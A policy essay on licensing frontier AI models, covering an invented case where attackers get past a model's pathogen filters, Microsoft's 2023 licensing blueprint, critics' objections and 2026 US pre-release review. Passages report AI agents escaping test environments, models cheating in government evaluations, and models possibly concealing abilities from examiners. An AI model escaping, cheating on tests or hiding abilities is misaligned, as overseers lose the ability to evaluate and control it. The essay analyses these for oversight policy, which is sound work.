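A tester needs about 3,000 requests without a failure to bring the chance of such a lucky result below 5%. The agency sends 3,000 of its own, and Heron passes by blocking them all. The attackers then start work, and on the fourth day they find a wording that gets past the filters on most questions about pathogens. The results are compatible because the 3,000 requests tested how Heron treats ordinary bad requests, while the attackers searched for the rare one that works.

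On September 10 the agency refuses the license. It names the failed requirement and describes the attack in a letter to Larkfield's security staff, but leaves the attack's wording out of the public notice. Larkfield has 30 days to appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision. It appeals, arguing that the attackers had an unfair advantage because in real use the company would have closed their account after a few suspicious requests. Within three weeks, the panel agrees that the test should have included account monitoring but upholds the refusal, because a patient attacker could keep opening new accounts.

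Larkfield's engineers want to use Heron to write code. The invented law requires separate permission for internal use, and the agency grants it for 40 named staff on machines with no outside connection. If the law had covered only release, the company could have let all its staff use the refused model and given the model access to its whole network on the day the letter arrived.

Larkfield rebuilds the filters and submits Heron again. This time the attackers fail for ten days, and on November 2 the agency grants a license with conditions. The weights must stay on approved servers, Larkfield must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it must repeat a short version of the tests every three months. The process has taken nine months since the first application, nearly eight weeks of that because of the refusal. The agency knows that one team could not beat the filters in ten days, but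 it has no reliable way to calculate how long a better team would need.

### What examiners in other industries know

FDA reviewers have much more to go on than an AI examiner would. Each phase of a drug's clinical trials needs its own permission, which reviewers take up to 30 days to decide on, and the drug usually has to complete three phases before approval. The reviewers know who will take the drug, at what dose, and which outcomes to count, and a comparison group shows what would have happened without it. An AI examiner is unsure of all these things. The patients in a trial resemble later patients, but the user who worries an AI examiner most may be one person in a million who intends harm. Users can also raise the "dose" after approval by giving the model more tools or computing power. A trial can compare how novices do on a laboratory task with and without a model's help, but the result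 will be weak evidence of how much the model would help a skilled and determined group.

Inspectors check new aircraft against a long code of measurable limits, built up over decades of accidents and tests. A two-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it reaches 400 feet after takeoff, and emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. Salvador credits this system with much of American aviation's safety record, which was two deaths in commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, at over ten million flights a year. When Airbus built the A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world, the FAA needed 32 special conditions on top of the standard code to cover its unusual features. For an AI model, nearly every requirement would be a special condition. An AI examiner doesn't know which measurements predict an accident. An airplane flies the same with an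 inspector aboard, but the examiner can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

Nuclear regulation resembles the stages of AI development most closely, because a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another license to run it. Examiners understand the physics well enough to trace an accident from a broken pipe to an overheating core to a release of radiation, and years of operation have shown how often pumps and valves fail. They can therefore estimate how likely the whole sequence is and require barriers against it. Mark and Scher compare these barriers to cutting models off from outside networks and preventing theft of their weights. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could cause a disaster, or good figures for how often each barrier fails. The escapes of 2026 have started to provide some of those figures.

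Examiners in these industries learned much of this after they had the power to refuse. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that its laboratory had checked only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress required evidence of safety the next year but did not require proof that medicines worked until 1962. That history is a fair argument against waiting for a complete science of AI testing. However, a toxicity test already existed in 1937, and an outside laboratory found the poison as soon as it ran one. Tests for hacking skill and weak filters in AI likewise already exist, and a law could require them. But AI testers do not yet have a test that a license could rely on to show whether a model would conceal its abilities from the examiner.

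## Microsoft's 2023 licensing blueprint

On May 25, 2023, nine days after Altman told senators that the most capable models should need a license, Microsoft published a licensing plan in *Governing AI*. The paper endorsed Altman's license for models and added a second one for the data centers that run them. Microsoft had a direct interest in both licenses. It had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips near Des Moines, Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI, which used Microsoft's machines there to develop GPT-4. Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4 through Azure, its cloud service.

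### The five points

First, Microsoft asked governments to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had completed that January. A presidential order could require companies that sell the government AI for important decisions to declare that they followed it. Second, Microsoft proposed requiring "safety brakes" that could shut off AI systems controlling power grids, water supplies or city traffic. Third, it proposed a legal framework, including licenses, based on how companies build AI. Fourth, it called for companies to disclose more about their systems and for universities and nonprofits to get more computing power. Fifth, it called for governments and companies to use AI together on social problems.

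Microsoft also promoted the plan abroad, presenting it to European readers that June in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) and publishing an Indian edition of *Governing AI* with the same five points.

### Who would carry which duty

Several companies may be involved in delivering a frontier model to its users, and each can control different risks. Microsoft therefore divided the technology into three layers, with different duties for each.

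| Layer | Example in 2023 | New license | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | None | Obey existing laws |
| Models | GPT-4 | For developers of "highly capable" models | Give notice of large training runs, test before release, use licensed data centers |
| Infrastructure | Microsoft's data centers in Iowa | For data center operators | Secure the site, check customers, be able to intervene in dangerous systems |

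Microsoft saw little need for new laws at the application layer. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender in mortgage decisions, and it would be just as liable if it used a model to make them. Enforcing such laws would take new skills, though, so Microsoft wanted existing regulators such as the FDA and the FAA to hire AI specialists. This would also build state technical capacity, but spread it across many agencies, each judging the uses of AI in its own field.

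Under the blueprint, if an electricity company wanted to switch power lines with software that used a model like GPT-4, OpenAI would need a license for the model. Microsoft would need a license for the data center and a way to step in if the software's controls failed. The software's developer would have to build in a safety brake, and the electricity company would have to test it regularly and prove that its staff remained in control.

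Microsoft compared these brakes to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by having the cable cut above a watching crowd. It also addressed the objection that a capable AI system might work around its brake, answering that outside experts at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found that neither could yet evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. But AI agents escaped from several test environments in 2026. Although escaping is not the same as resisting a shutdown, the weakness of current models is no longer a good reason to trust a brake.

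### The license for models

Microsoft wanted to license only a small number of models at the frontier. It called training compute a workable but imperfect way to decide which models to cover, one that better algorithms would soon undermine. It proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it "in short order" with one based on dangerous capabilities, but gave no number for either threshold.

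The developer of a covered model would have to:

- notify the regulator before large training runs
- assess the risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected abilities
- have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release, with other checkpoints along the way
- deploy it only in licensed data centers, for permitted uses
- keep monitoring it after release

The first of these is only a duty to notify. Microsoft wrote of a license "to develop or deploy" a model, which left open whether a developer would need permission before training. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith about this on September 12, 2023, at a hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. "Mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy," Smith answered, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He thought a developer might also have to tell an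 independent authority when a training run began and ended.

Smith compared the idea to aircraft certification. Boeing has to get a new airplane certified before United Airlines can fly it, and a future model, which he called GPT-12, would likewise need certification and a license before anyone could use it. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. The main burden would then have fallen on OpenAI, and Microsoft could have built products on the approved model without a separate license for each.

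Microsoft's second license, for data center operators, could have protected the weights during training, which a license to deploy does not. But the company described its scope inconsistently. In one place it wanted developers to use approved data centers to both develop and deploy their models. In another it wanted to license operators whose data centers developers used for "testing or deployment", which would exclude a site used only for training.

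Microsoft's plan left out much of what a working license needs, including a deadline for the regulator's decisions, a way to appeal them and grounds for withdrawing a license. When Ossoff asked how to stop the government from slowing everything down, Smith proposed combining industry standards, national regulation and international coordination. Countries would accept one another's approvals, as they do in aviation, where an airplane can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. That would spare developers several reviews, but without a detailed code like aviation's, each country would have to trust the others' judgment about whether testers had tried hard enough.

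### Know your cloud, customers and content

Microsoft wanted to extend the know-your-customer principle from banking to AI in three directions, under the name KY3C.

Under "know your cloud," model developers would have to use licensed data centers, whose operators had met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and possibly for compliance with export controls. The operators could help the regulator confirm that developers had their licenses, and might report any use of computing large enough to suggest a frontier training run. Developers and operators would thus check each other, unless a developer ran its models in its own data centers, which Microsoft's plan allowed. A regulator would then have to inspect the developer directly.

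The "know your customers" duty would fall on whichever company dealt with the customer directly, at least for sensitive uses, whether that was the model's developer, the maker of an application or the data center's operator. The duty went further than the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024, which covered people renting computing power, because it also covered people who only used a model running on someone else's machines. If a hospital bought a chatbot from a start-up that used GPT-4 on Azure, three companies might each be able to keep records on the hospital. Microsoft said that who should hold which data needed more thought. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Smith (2023) accepted that the rules would have to balance crime prevention against privacy and free expression, and proposed limiting them to the riskiest uses.

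The duty to "know your content" would benefit the public by having companies label images, video and audio that AI had generated or altered, at least where deception could do serious harm. Smith pointed to a technical standards group that Microsoft had founded with Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Sony and Truepic. He was less sure about labeling text. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether people had a right to know that a robot had written something, Smith said generally yes, but noted that politicians do not announce which paragraphs of a speech their staff drafted.

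### A new agency

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for a new government agency and wanted it to license models and data centers. Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a license was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but could not address every harm. He did not want the new agency to take over drug approvals from the FDA, for instance.

Smith also supported Blumenthal and Hawley's independent oversight body, and compared their scheme to a driving test that a developer must pass before offering a model. This was stricter than the senators' published text, which mentioned only registration, though Blumenthal also called the scheme a licensing regime at the hearing.

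### What Microsoft would have had to obey

Some of the plan would have bound Microsoft directly. It would have needed a license to operate its data centers, with continuing duties on security, customers and emergency intervention. It would also have had to label some of the content its products generated, and if it trained a highly capable model itself, it would have needed the same license as OpenAI. Smith told the committee that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation by developers, including Microsoft.

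Many of the duties resembled work Microsoft was already doing. The company described its internal AI standard as closely aligned with NIST's framework. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had carried out about 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. At a start-up the size of Suleyman's Inflection, even a small compliance department would have been a large share of the staff.

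The data center license was the part most likely to favor Microsoft. In its principles on AI competition, Microsoft (2024) named itself, Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM as the larger established firms that own such data centers, alongside Chinese firms and smaller specialists. All five American companies had the money and security staff to meet new standards. A city water utility that wanted AI to run its pumps could in theory have licensed its own machines, but it would probably have rented from one of the big cloud companies.

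Small developers might have benefited because they could have met the physical security requirements by renting from a licensed operator rather than building a secure site. But they would have depended more on these operators, some of which also sell AI products. Under the customer rules, Microsoft could have had to report a rival's training runs to the government and collect information about that rival's customers. A rule against using such information in its own AI business would have reduced this conflict of interest, but Microsoft did not propose one.

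### The criticism and Microsoft's answer

Several of these worries came up at the September hearing, though the critics there did not attack the data center license by name. Hawley told the companies' representatives that he had no doubt AI would benefit their businesses, but wanted to know whether it would benefit Americans. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that AI tools should be available to everyone, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". His point could still be right even though Nvidia, which sells chips, gains when more companies can build AI.

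Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that companies use audits, assessments and certifications to turn law into a box-checking exercise that entrenches their business models. He called these tools necessary but insufficient, and wanted liability for harm and outright bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition. He did not single out licenses, but most of Microsoft's conditions are procedures of this kind, and a company could follow all of them and still sell a product he thought should not exist.

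Smith raised the problem of concentration himself. He told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it, and that developers who did not need one should not have to apply. Microsoft had stated in the blueprint that a licensed operator need not be a giant cloud provider, and that developers would be able to choose among several vendors or build their own infrastructure. In his written testimony, Smith added that Congress should consider the effect on open-source models.

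These answers deal with who may apply, but the objection is mostly about who can afford to comply. Microsoft published no estimate of what either license would cost, so nobody could compare the burden on a start-up with the burden on Microsoft. A license with lighter duties for small operators would have been a better answer, as long as it still protected the weights, since spies would target small companies too.

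The data center license also had a practical weakness, because dangerous models could run outside the licensed data centers. Ossoff asked how anyone could control a dangerous model loaded onto a device without an internet connection. Hartzog replied that trying to track everything would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale and would still fail. Dally pointed out that the weights of even very large models fit on a big USB drive, and that developers could train models in other countries. Smith gave the example of a small academic model that does only four things well but could help create the next virus. He hoped that safety controls in Microsoft's data centers would stop such a model from doing harm there, but those controls would not affect a copy running elsewhere.

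Hawley's exchange with Smith about children showed how a company can gain from supporting a law that does not exist yet. Microsoft let 13-year-olds use Bing Chat, which had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife that February. Hawley asked Smith to commit to a higher age limit and a reliable age check. Smith defended the chatbot as useful for algebra homework, said Microsoft had fixed the fault within a day, and offered to discuss the right age later. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith replied, "I'm not asking for trust," and pointed to the licensing obligation the senators had proposed. Hawley reminded him that no such obligation existed. Smith could support a license that Congress might never pass without any immediate loss to Microsoft, but a higher age limit would have lost the company some users right away.

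### From licenses to export rules and voluntary tests

Smith also connected the data center license to foreign policy. He told the September hearing that the United States led in chips, cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and might need export rules that covered all three together. Under such rules, Nvidia could sell chips to a country that worried Washington if they went to a trusted, licensed data center that ran the model securely, checked its customers and blocked certain uses. The Biden administration's chip-diffusion rule of January 2025 took a similar approach with its authorizations for data centers. Microsoft stood to gain from this approach because a trusted American cloud company would be an obvious operator for those data centers.

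By the time Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, he was focused on getting the export rules right, according to Axios (2025). He argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely will win the AI race. Five days later, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the diffusion rule. Cristiano Lima-Strong wrote in his introduction to the hearing transcript in Tech Policy Press that Smith, Altman and the heads of AMD and CoreWeave had urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach to AI.

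That differs sharply from "Let's require licenses", which Smith had told the Judiciary subcommittee less than two years earlier. But the later hearing was about American competitiveness, and its chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, was hostile to regulation. According to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, Cruz seemed to oppose any certification regime and spoke of "busy-body bureaucracy". Witnesses adapt to their audience, so Smith's change of emphasis is weak evidence that Microsoft had abandoned licensing. His export argument was also consistent with what he had said in 2023, since he still wanted rules on where American technology went.

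Microsoft's testing agreement with the US center, announced on May 5, 2026, put part of the 2023 plan into practice without a license. The center can evaluate Microsoft's models before release, which the blueprint had proposed as a condition of permission. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreement to officials' alarm at the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos and to the Trump administration's July 2025 pledge to vet models with the companies. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft would also submit models to the British institute. The company said the tests would help it "stay ahead of risks" such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

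Under the 2023 plan, a model that failed its tests would presumably not have received a license, whereas under the 2026 agreement Microsoft learns of the failure and decides what to do. The agreement also leaves out licensed data centers, which had been Microsoft's main addition to Altman's proposal.

Suleyman called for licenses in *The Coming Wave* before he joined Microsoft, so the proposal was never a company position. In 2023, a license for models would have applied mainly to Microsoft's partner OpenAI, but now it could also apply to models from Suleyman's division at Microsoft.

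## The case against licensing, and the replies

Sixteen days after Microsoft published its blueprint, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would do little good and some harm. They treated it as a form of non-proliferation, like nuclear weapons controls, in which only approved companies may build the best models. Other critics added that officials could not judge a model even with access to it, that licenses protect large companies, and that control of AI would end up in very few hands. Evidence since 2023 has strengthened some of these objections and weakened others.

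### Whether a license can keep models from spreading

Kapoor and Narayanan start with the people who would ignore a license. To catch them, a government has to watch data centers for large training runs. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the government would have to watch ever smaller runs in ever more countries, until the surveillance became "draconian". Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, took 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 60 days, which they priced at under $1 million. The sum is easy to check:

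384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours ≈ 553,000 chip-hours

At the quoted rents of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the run would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. The estimate is at the low end of that range, but thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure.

The same trend applies to larger models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the cost of one training run at $70 million. At the rates of improvement that make compute thresholds outdated, matching that run two years later would have cost roughly $5 million, not counting staff, data and failed runs.

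Kapoor and Narayanan thought a license would gain "a few years" at most. The British institute now estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill. The license for the invented model Heron came three and a half months after the application for release, so an open-weight rival could have closed at least half of that gap. The objection about timing is therefore stronger than it was in 2023.

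The two were less accurate about who would catch up. They expected the number of capable developers to grow too large to police, but the best open-weight models in the British comparison come from a few Chinese companies. One of them, DeepSeek, is short of chips for a frontier model. A government can find companies of that size, but it can't make foreign ones apply for a license. An American agency could forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed foreign model, which would affect many business customers, but anyone could still download the weights.

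In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who runs the research and teaching group fast.ai, suggested another way around a license. He pointed out that people owned more computing power for games than companies used for AI, and that volunteers could pool it over the internet to train a model. But chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and home connections are hundreds of times slower than the links in the clusters that Biden's order covered. No frontier model is known to have been trained this way.

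A license that cannot stop models from spreading may still be useful, because it can require a developer to guard its weights and isolate its tests. These requirements matter most for the few companies at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay treats licensing as a question of who may build a model, so it does not address harm from a developer's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

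### Whether officials could judge one

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, examines whether the state could carry out licensing. They point out that an approval test works best when it resembles real use, as a crash test imitates common collisions. A general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, so they doubt that anyone can write a standard for it. They also ask which updates to a model would need a new license.

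The FDA already has to regulate AI products that change after approval. It had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, and it has been exploring plans that let one approval cover limited later updates, but not use in a different group of patients. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved the time by relying on weaker evidence. Even a 10-month review would take longer than a frontier model keeps its lead over competitors.

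Since the article appeared, government testers have shown that they can examine models without a standard for every use. The British institute picked a few severe dangers and tested whether each model could contribute to them. Its results on Mythos Preview and on companies' safeguards answer much of Guha and colleagues' objection as it applies to hacking and weak filters. The results do not address biased hiring or bad medical advice. Those harms depend on where people use the model, and existing agencies are better placed to judge them.

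Guha and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia as sources of advice on how someone might start a pandemic, and found substantially similar pointers. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but an examiner should still compare a model's answers with public sources, because refusing a license over information that anyone can look up protects nobody.

A harder problem is showing that a model lacks an ability. The British institute has seen models cheat in its evaluations and has shown that small token budgets hide what agents can do, so a test that finds an ability is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* that if developers with full access to their own models can't predict or eliminate false answers, it is unclear how a government could certify a model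 as safe, and the certificate would give a false sense of security. This is a good argument against a license that declares a model safe. It is weaker against a license that records which attacks the model withstood and for how long, though the public may well take both to mean the same thing.

Companies' own tests can mislead in the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what the doctor already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety is not a property of a model. The Berkman Klein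 Center (2024) quotes the argument that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

The sepsis tool failed because hospitals differ from the test data. A model's ability to write a working attack on a network depends less on who is asking than on the model's tools and tokens, which a tester can supply generously. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) take a middle position in *An FDA for AI?*, warning against copying the drug approval system whole. They think FDA-style approval, "simplistically applied", would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put meaningful probabilities on many of the harms.

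Competence also depends on which government does the testing. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained in 2026 that senior US officials lacked experience with frontier AI, and that staff at the US center had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Any such order didn't stop all work, since the center published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. But an agency with $10 million a year and no permanent director could not run a licensing system, even if British evidence shows that a state can test models well.

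### Who could afford a license

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave state-of-the-art development to a handful of companies. Evidence from other licensed industries gives this argument some support. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new drugs and biological products, which found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.1 billion. Another study found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. The evidence on licensed occupations is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces both employment in the licensed jobs and the wages of people without a license, and other studies found that quality improves less and less as the requirements tighten. But service improved when governments began to license previously unregulated health care work.

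The drug figure needs care, because most of the money goes on research and trials, not on the application. For frontier AI, the cost of examination looks small beside the cost of computing. Ten examiners paid the British institute's top salary of about $195,000 would cost roughly $1 million for half a year:

$1 million ÷ $70 million ≈ 1.4%

The developer's own testing would cost more, though a careful company does much of it anyway. Delay is probably the larger burden. A wait of three and a half months would annoy Google but could bankrupt a start-up whose only product is the model under review. Deadlines and a faster queue for newcomers would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

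A law that licenses only the largest firms spares newcomers but misses some of the danger. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses for dominant platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would not have covered it then.

The two main objections are also in some tension, because a license that nobody can enforce seems unlikely to concentrate the market in a few companies. Both can be true if law-abiding start-ups obey and foreign developers do not. But foreign open-weight models would then still compete with the licensed companies, so licensing would protect those companies less than Kapoor and Narayanan feared.

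### Power and open research

Howard's essay was a reply to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and it takes the argument about concentration further:

1. A model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
2. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee will therefore let the public use models only through a narrow service, such as a chat window.
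3. The people inside the companies keep the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.
4. Everyone else who wants power will try to steal the model, build one, or take over the company or agency that controls it.

In his view, the licensing board that decides who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world. He wanted open models instead, so that as many people as possible could find threats and defend against them, as they do with open-source software.

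The first step is right, but the second does not follow from it. Anderljung and colleagues did not ask for a guarantee, and they would have allowed a model with no severe risk to be released without special conditions. Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with that, because the harm happened before the public had the model. Howard could answer that giving a model hacking tools counts as using it. But then the rules on use that he prefers would have to apply inside the laboratories, as some licenses would.

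The concentration he feared can also arise without licensing. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public on its own judgment. Writing for OpenAI, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories already largely set their own rules and that public standards would reduce their power. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is a fair description of 2026.

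Howard's worry about the board itself has become more serious since the White House removed the US center's director in 2026 and officials halted its public reports. A licensing agency under the same control could hold back the models of a company that had fallen out of favor. Written standards and a quick appeal to a court would limit such abuse, though an agency that wanted to punish a company could still do a lot of damage by delaying its decisions.

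Licensing could also limit open research. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that when thousands of applications run on one model, they share its flaws. For example, every employer might reject the same job applicant because they all use the same screening tool. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test the best models. Guha and colleagues add that a license could make it harder for users to find problems after release. An agency could require licensees to give outside researchers access. That would help with testing, but it would not let a university study or modify a model as freely as it can with downloaded weights.

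### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, critics can also argue that publishing weights is protected speech, so requiring a license to release them would be like requiring a license to print a book. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to demand permission before someone publishes, and a 1996 ruling in favor of Daniel Bernstein treated the source code of an encryption program as speech.

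Unlike source code, weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and even specialists can extract only fragments of meaning from them. This supports Mark and Scher's view that courts would probably not protect weights. Supporters of open models can reply that researchers do study weights and publish them so that others can check their work.

Even a license that courts accept would need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. The free-speech objection is strongest against licenses for open-weight models, because a company that sells access to a closed model could hardly raise it about weights it does not publish.

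### What critics would do instead

Critics of licensing mostly accept that governments should do something. Each alternative they favor covers some dangers and misses others.

| Alternative | How it works | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Victims sue whoever caused the harm | Harms too large to pay for, or that nobody can trace |
| Disclosure | Companies publish test results, safety plans and incidents | A danger that a company reports truthfully and releases anyway |
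| Audits | Outsiders check a company's safety work | Changes between audits; dangers that the audit standard omits |
| Rules on uses | Agencies regulate AI in medicine, power grids and similar settings | Criminals, and accidents before any customer has the model |

Howard would mostly hold the person who misuses a tool responsible, rather than its maker. That leaves developers with little financial reason to improve their filters. Making them liable would give them a reason, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. If a pathogen killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the damages would be $10 trillion. Anthropic might be worth $900 billion.

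Supporters of disclosure point to securities law, under which Congress, after the 1929 crash, made companies report material risks every year, every quarter and whenever something important happened. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, from Asimov's Addendum, credits those reports with supporting the auditors, banks and journalists who keep most firms honest. Narayanan and Kapoor called for transparency reports from AI companies the same month they attacked licensing, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that provide for published safety frameworks and incident reports. However, people who might die in an epidemic can't escape the risk the way investors can by selling their shares after a bad report. Guha and colleagues add that an agency needs technical staff to check whether a disclosure is true, so disclosure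 still requires state capacity.

Opponents of licensing prefer audits and accident reports. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) argues that third-party audits under government oversight would let officials verify companies' claims without hiring nearly as many people as licensing would require. But auditors paid by the company may be lenient, and most proposals have them visit once a year. The British institute estimated in 2026 that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold between yearly audits.

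Rules on uses are the best answer to failures like the sepsis tool's. They can also stop some attacks at a physical bottleneck, whichever model the attacker used. Guha and colleagues suggest controlling the materials needed to make a bioweapon, and a 2026 California bill would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, since an attacker needs little more than a computer.

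Some opponents of licensing dislike these alternatives too. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* lists audits, liability for developers and "nutrition labels" for algorithms alongside licensing as parts of an "onslaught" of regulation. Brookings, by contrast, argued in 2023 that licensing alone was insufficient, especially if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities.

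### How the laboratories changed position

Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed system of government approval before release would be disastrous. He was answering the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, who had invited that answer by framing approval as a threat to America's lead. Still, critics who thought OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors have to explain why it stopped asking for it when it was one of the largest companies in the field.

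In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed mandatory evaluation of the most capable models without a licensing requirement. The US center would evaluate these models before public release, once it had the staff to do so. It would recommend safeguards but have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but could release the model without penalty if the center missed its deadline. Companies would also hire outside auditors every year, and federal law would override state rules on the same risks.

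After the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the disclosures by other companies, Lehane wrote on September 9 that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, which would apply only to the "handful" of laboratories at the frontier and would not restrict open models as such. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills and admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* called this a reversal and reported that critics close to the White House believed the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance.

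OpenAI's request was narrower than some coverage suggested. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the demands, but Lehane's post describes such a test as one OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before using it more widely inside the company. Lehane wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose giving a government agency the power to stop it.

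Six days later OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits, its first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's abilities significantly. In a post on X quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, he said that "pacing" development did not mean stopping it. A safety case written before training is close to what Larkfield had to submit for its permit, except that OpenAI judges its own safety cases.

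Anthropic went further than OpenAI in October, when it circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model, but only in extreme cases and with a judge's approval (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Under licensing, a developer must satisfy an examiner before selling a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can sell the model unless the government persuades a court to block it, and under OpenAI's June plan, the developer decides.

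## US government review of models before release in 2026

The White House and the Commerce Department began reviewing frontier models without a new law while companies and their critics argued over what Congress should require. In early April 2026, the federal government's only procedure for examining models before release was its testing center's voluntary agreements. By the end of June, officials had caused one company to take two models offline and persuaded another to delay a public launch.

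### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic prompted government review when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking skill. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government so they could find and repair weaknesses first. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the model found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The government later adopted much the same arrangement, in which chosen defenders get a model before everyone else.

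Officials disagreed about how much further to go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, the national cyber director, pressed for more attention to security, while David Sacks was wary of delays. On May 21 Trump called off the signing of a draft order, apparently because he found it too restrictive, and Politico published the draft the next day. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Lawfare). The main change cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

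Much of the order deals with protecting computers rather than examining models. It told agencies to strengthen their own defenses and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. It also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

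### What section 3 provides

Section 3 created the review of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to design it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, the testing center's parent, but did not have to give the center a role. In the text that the White House issued, the review works like this:

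1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
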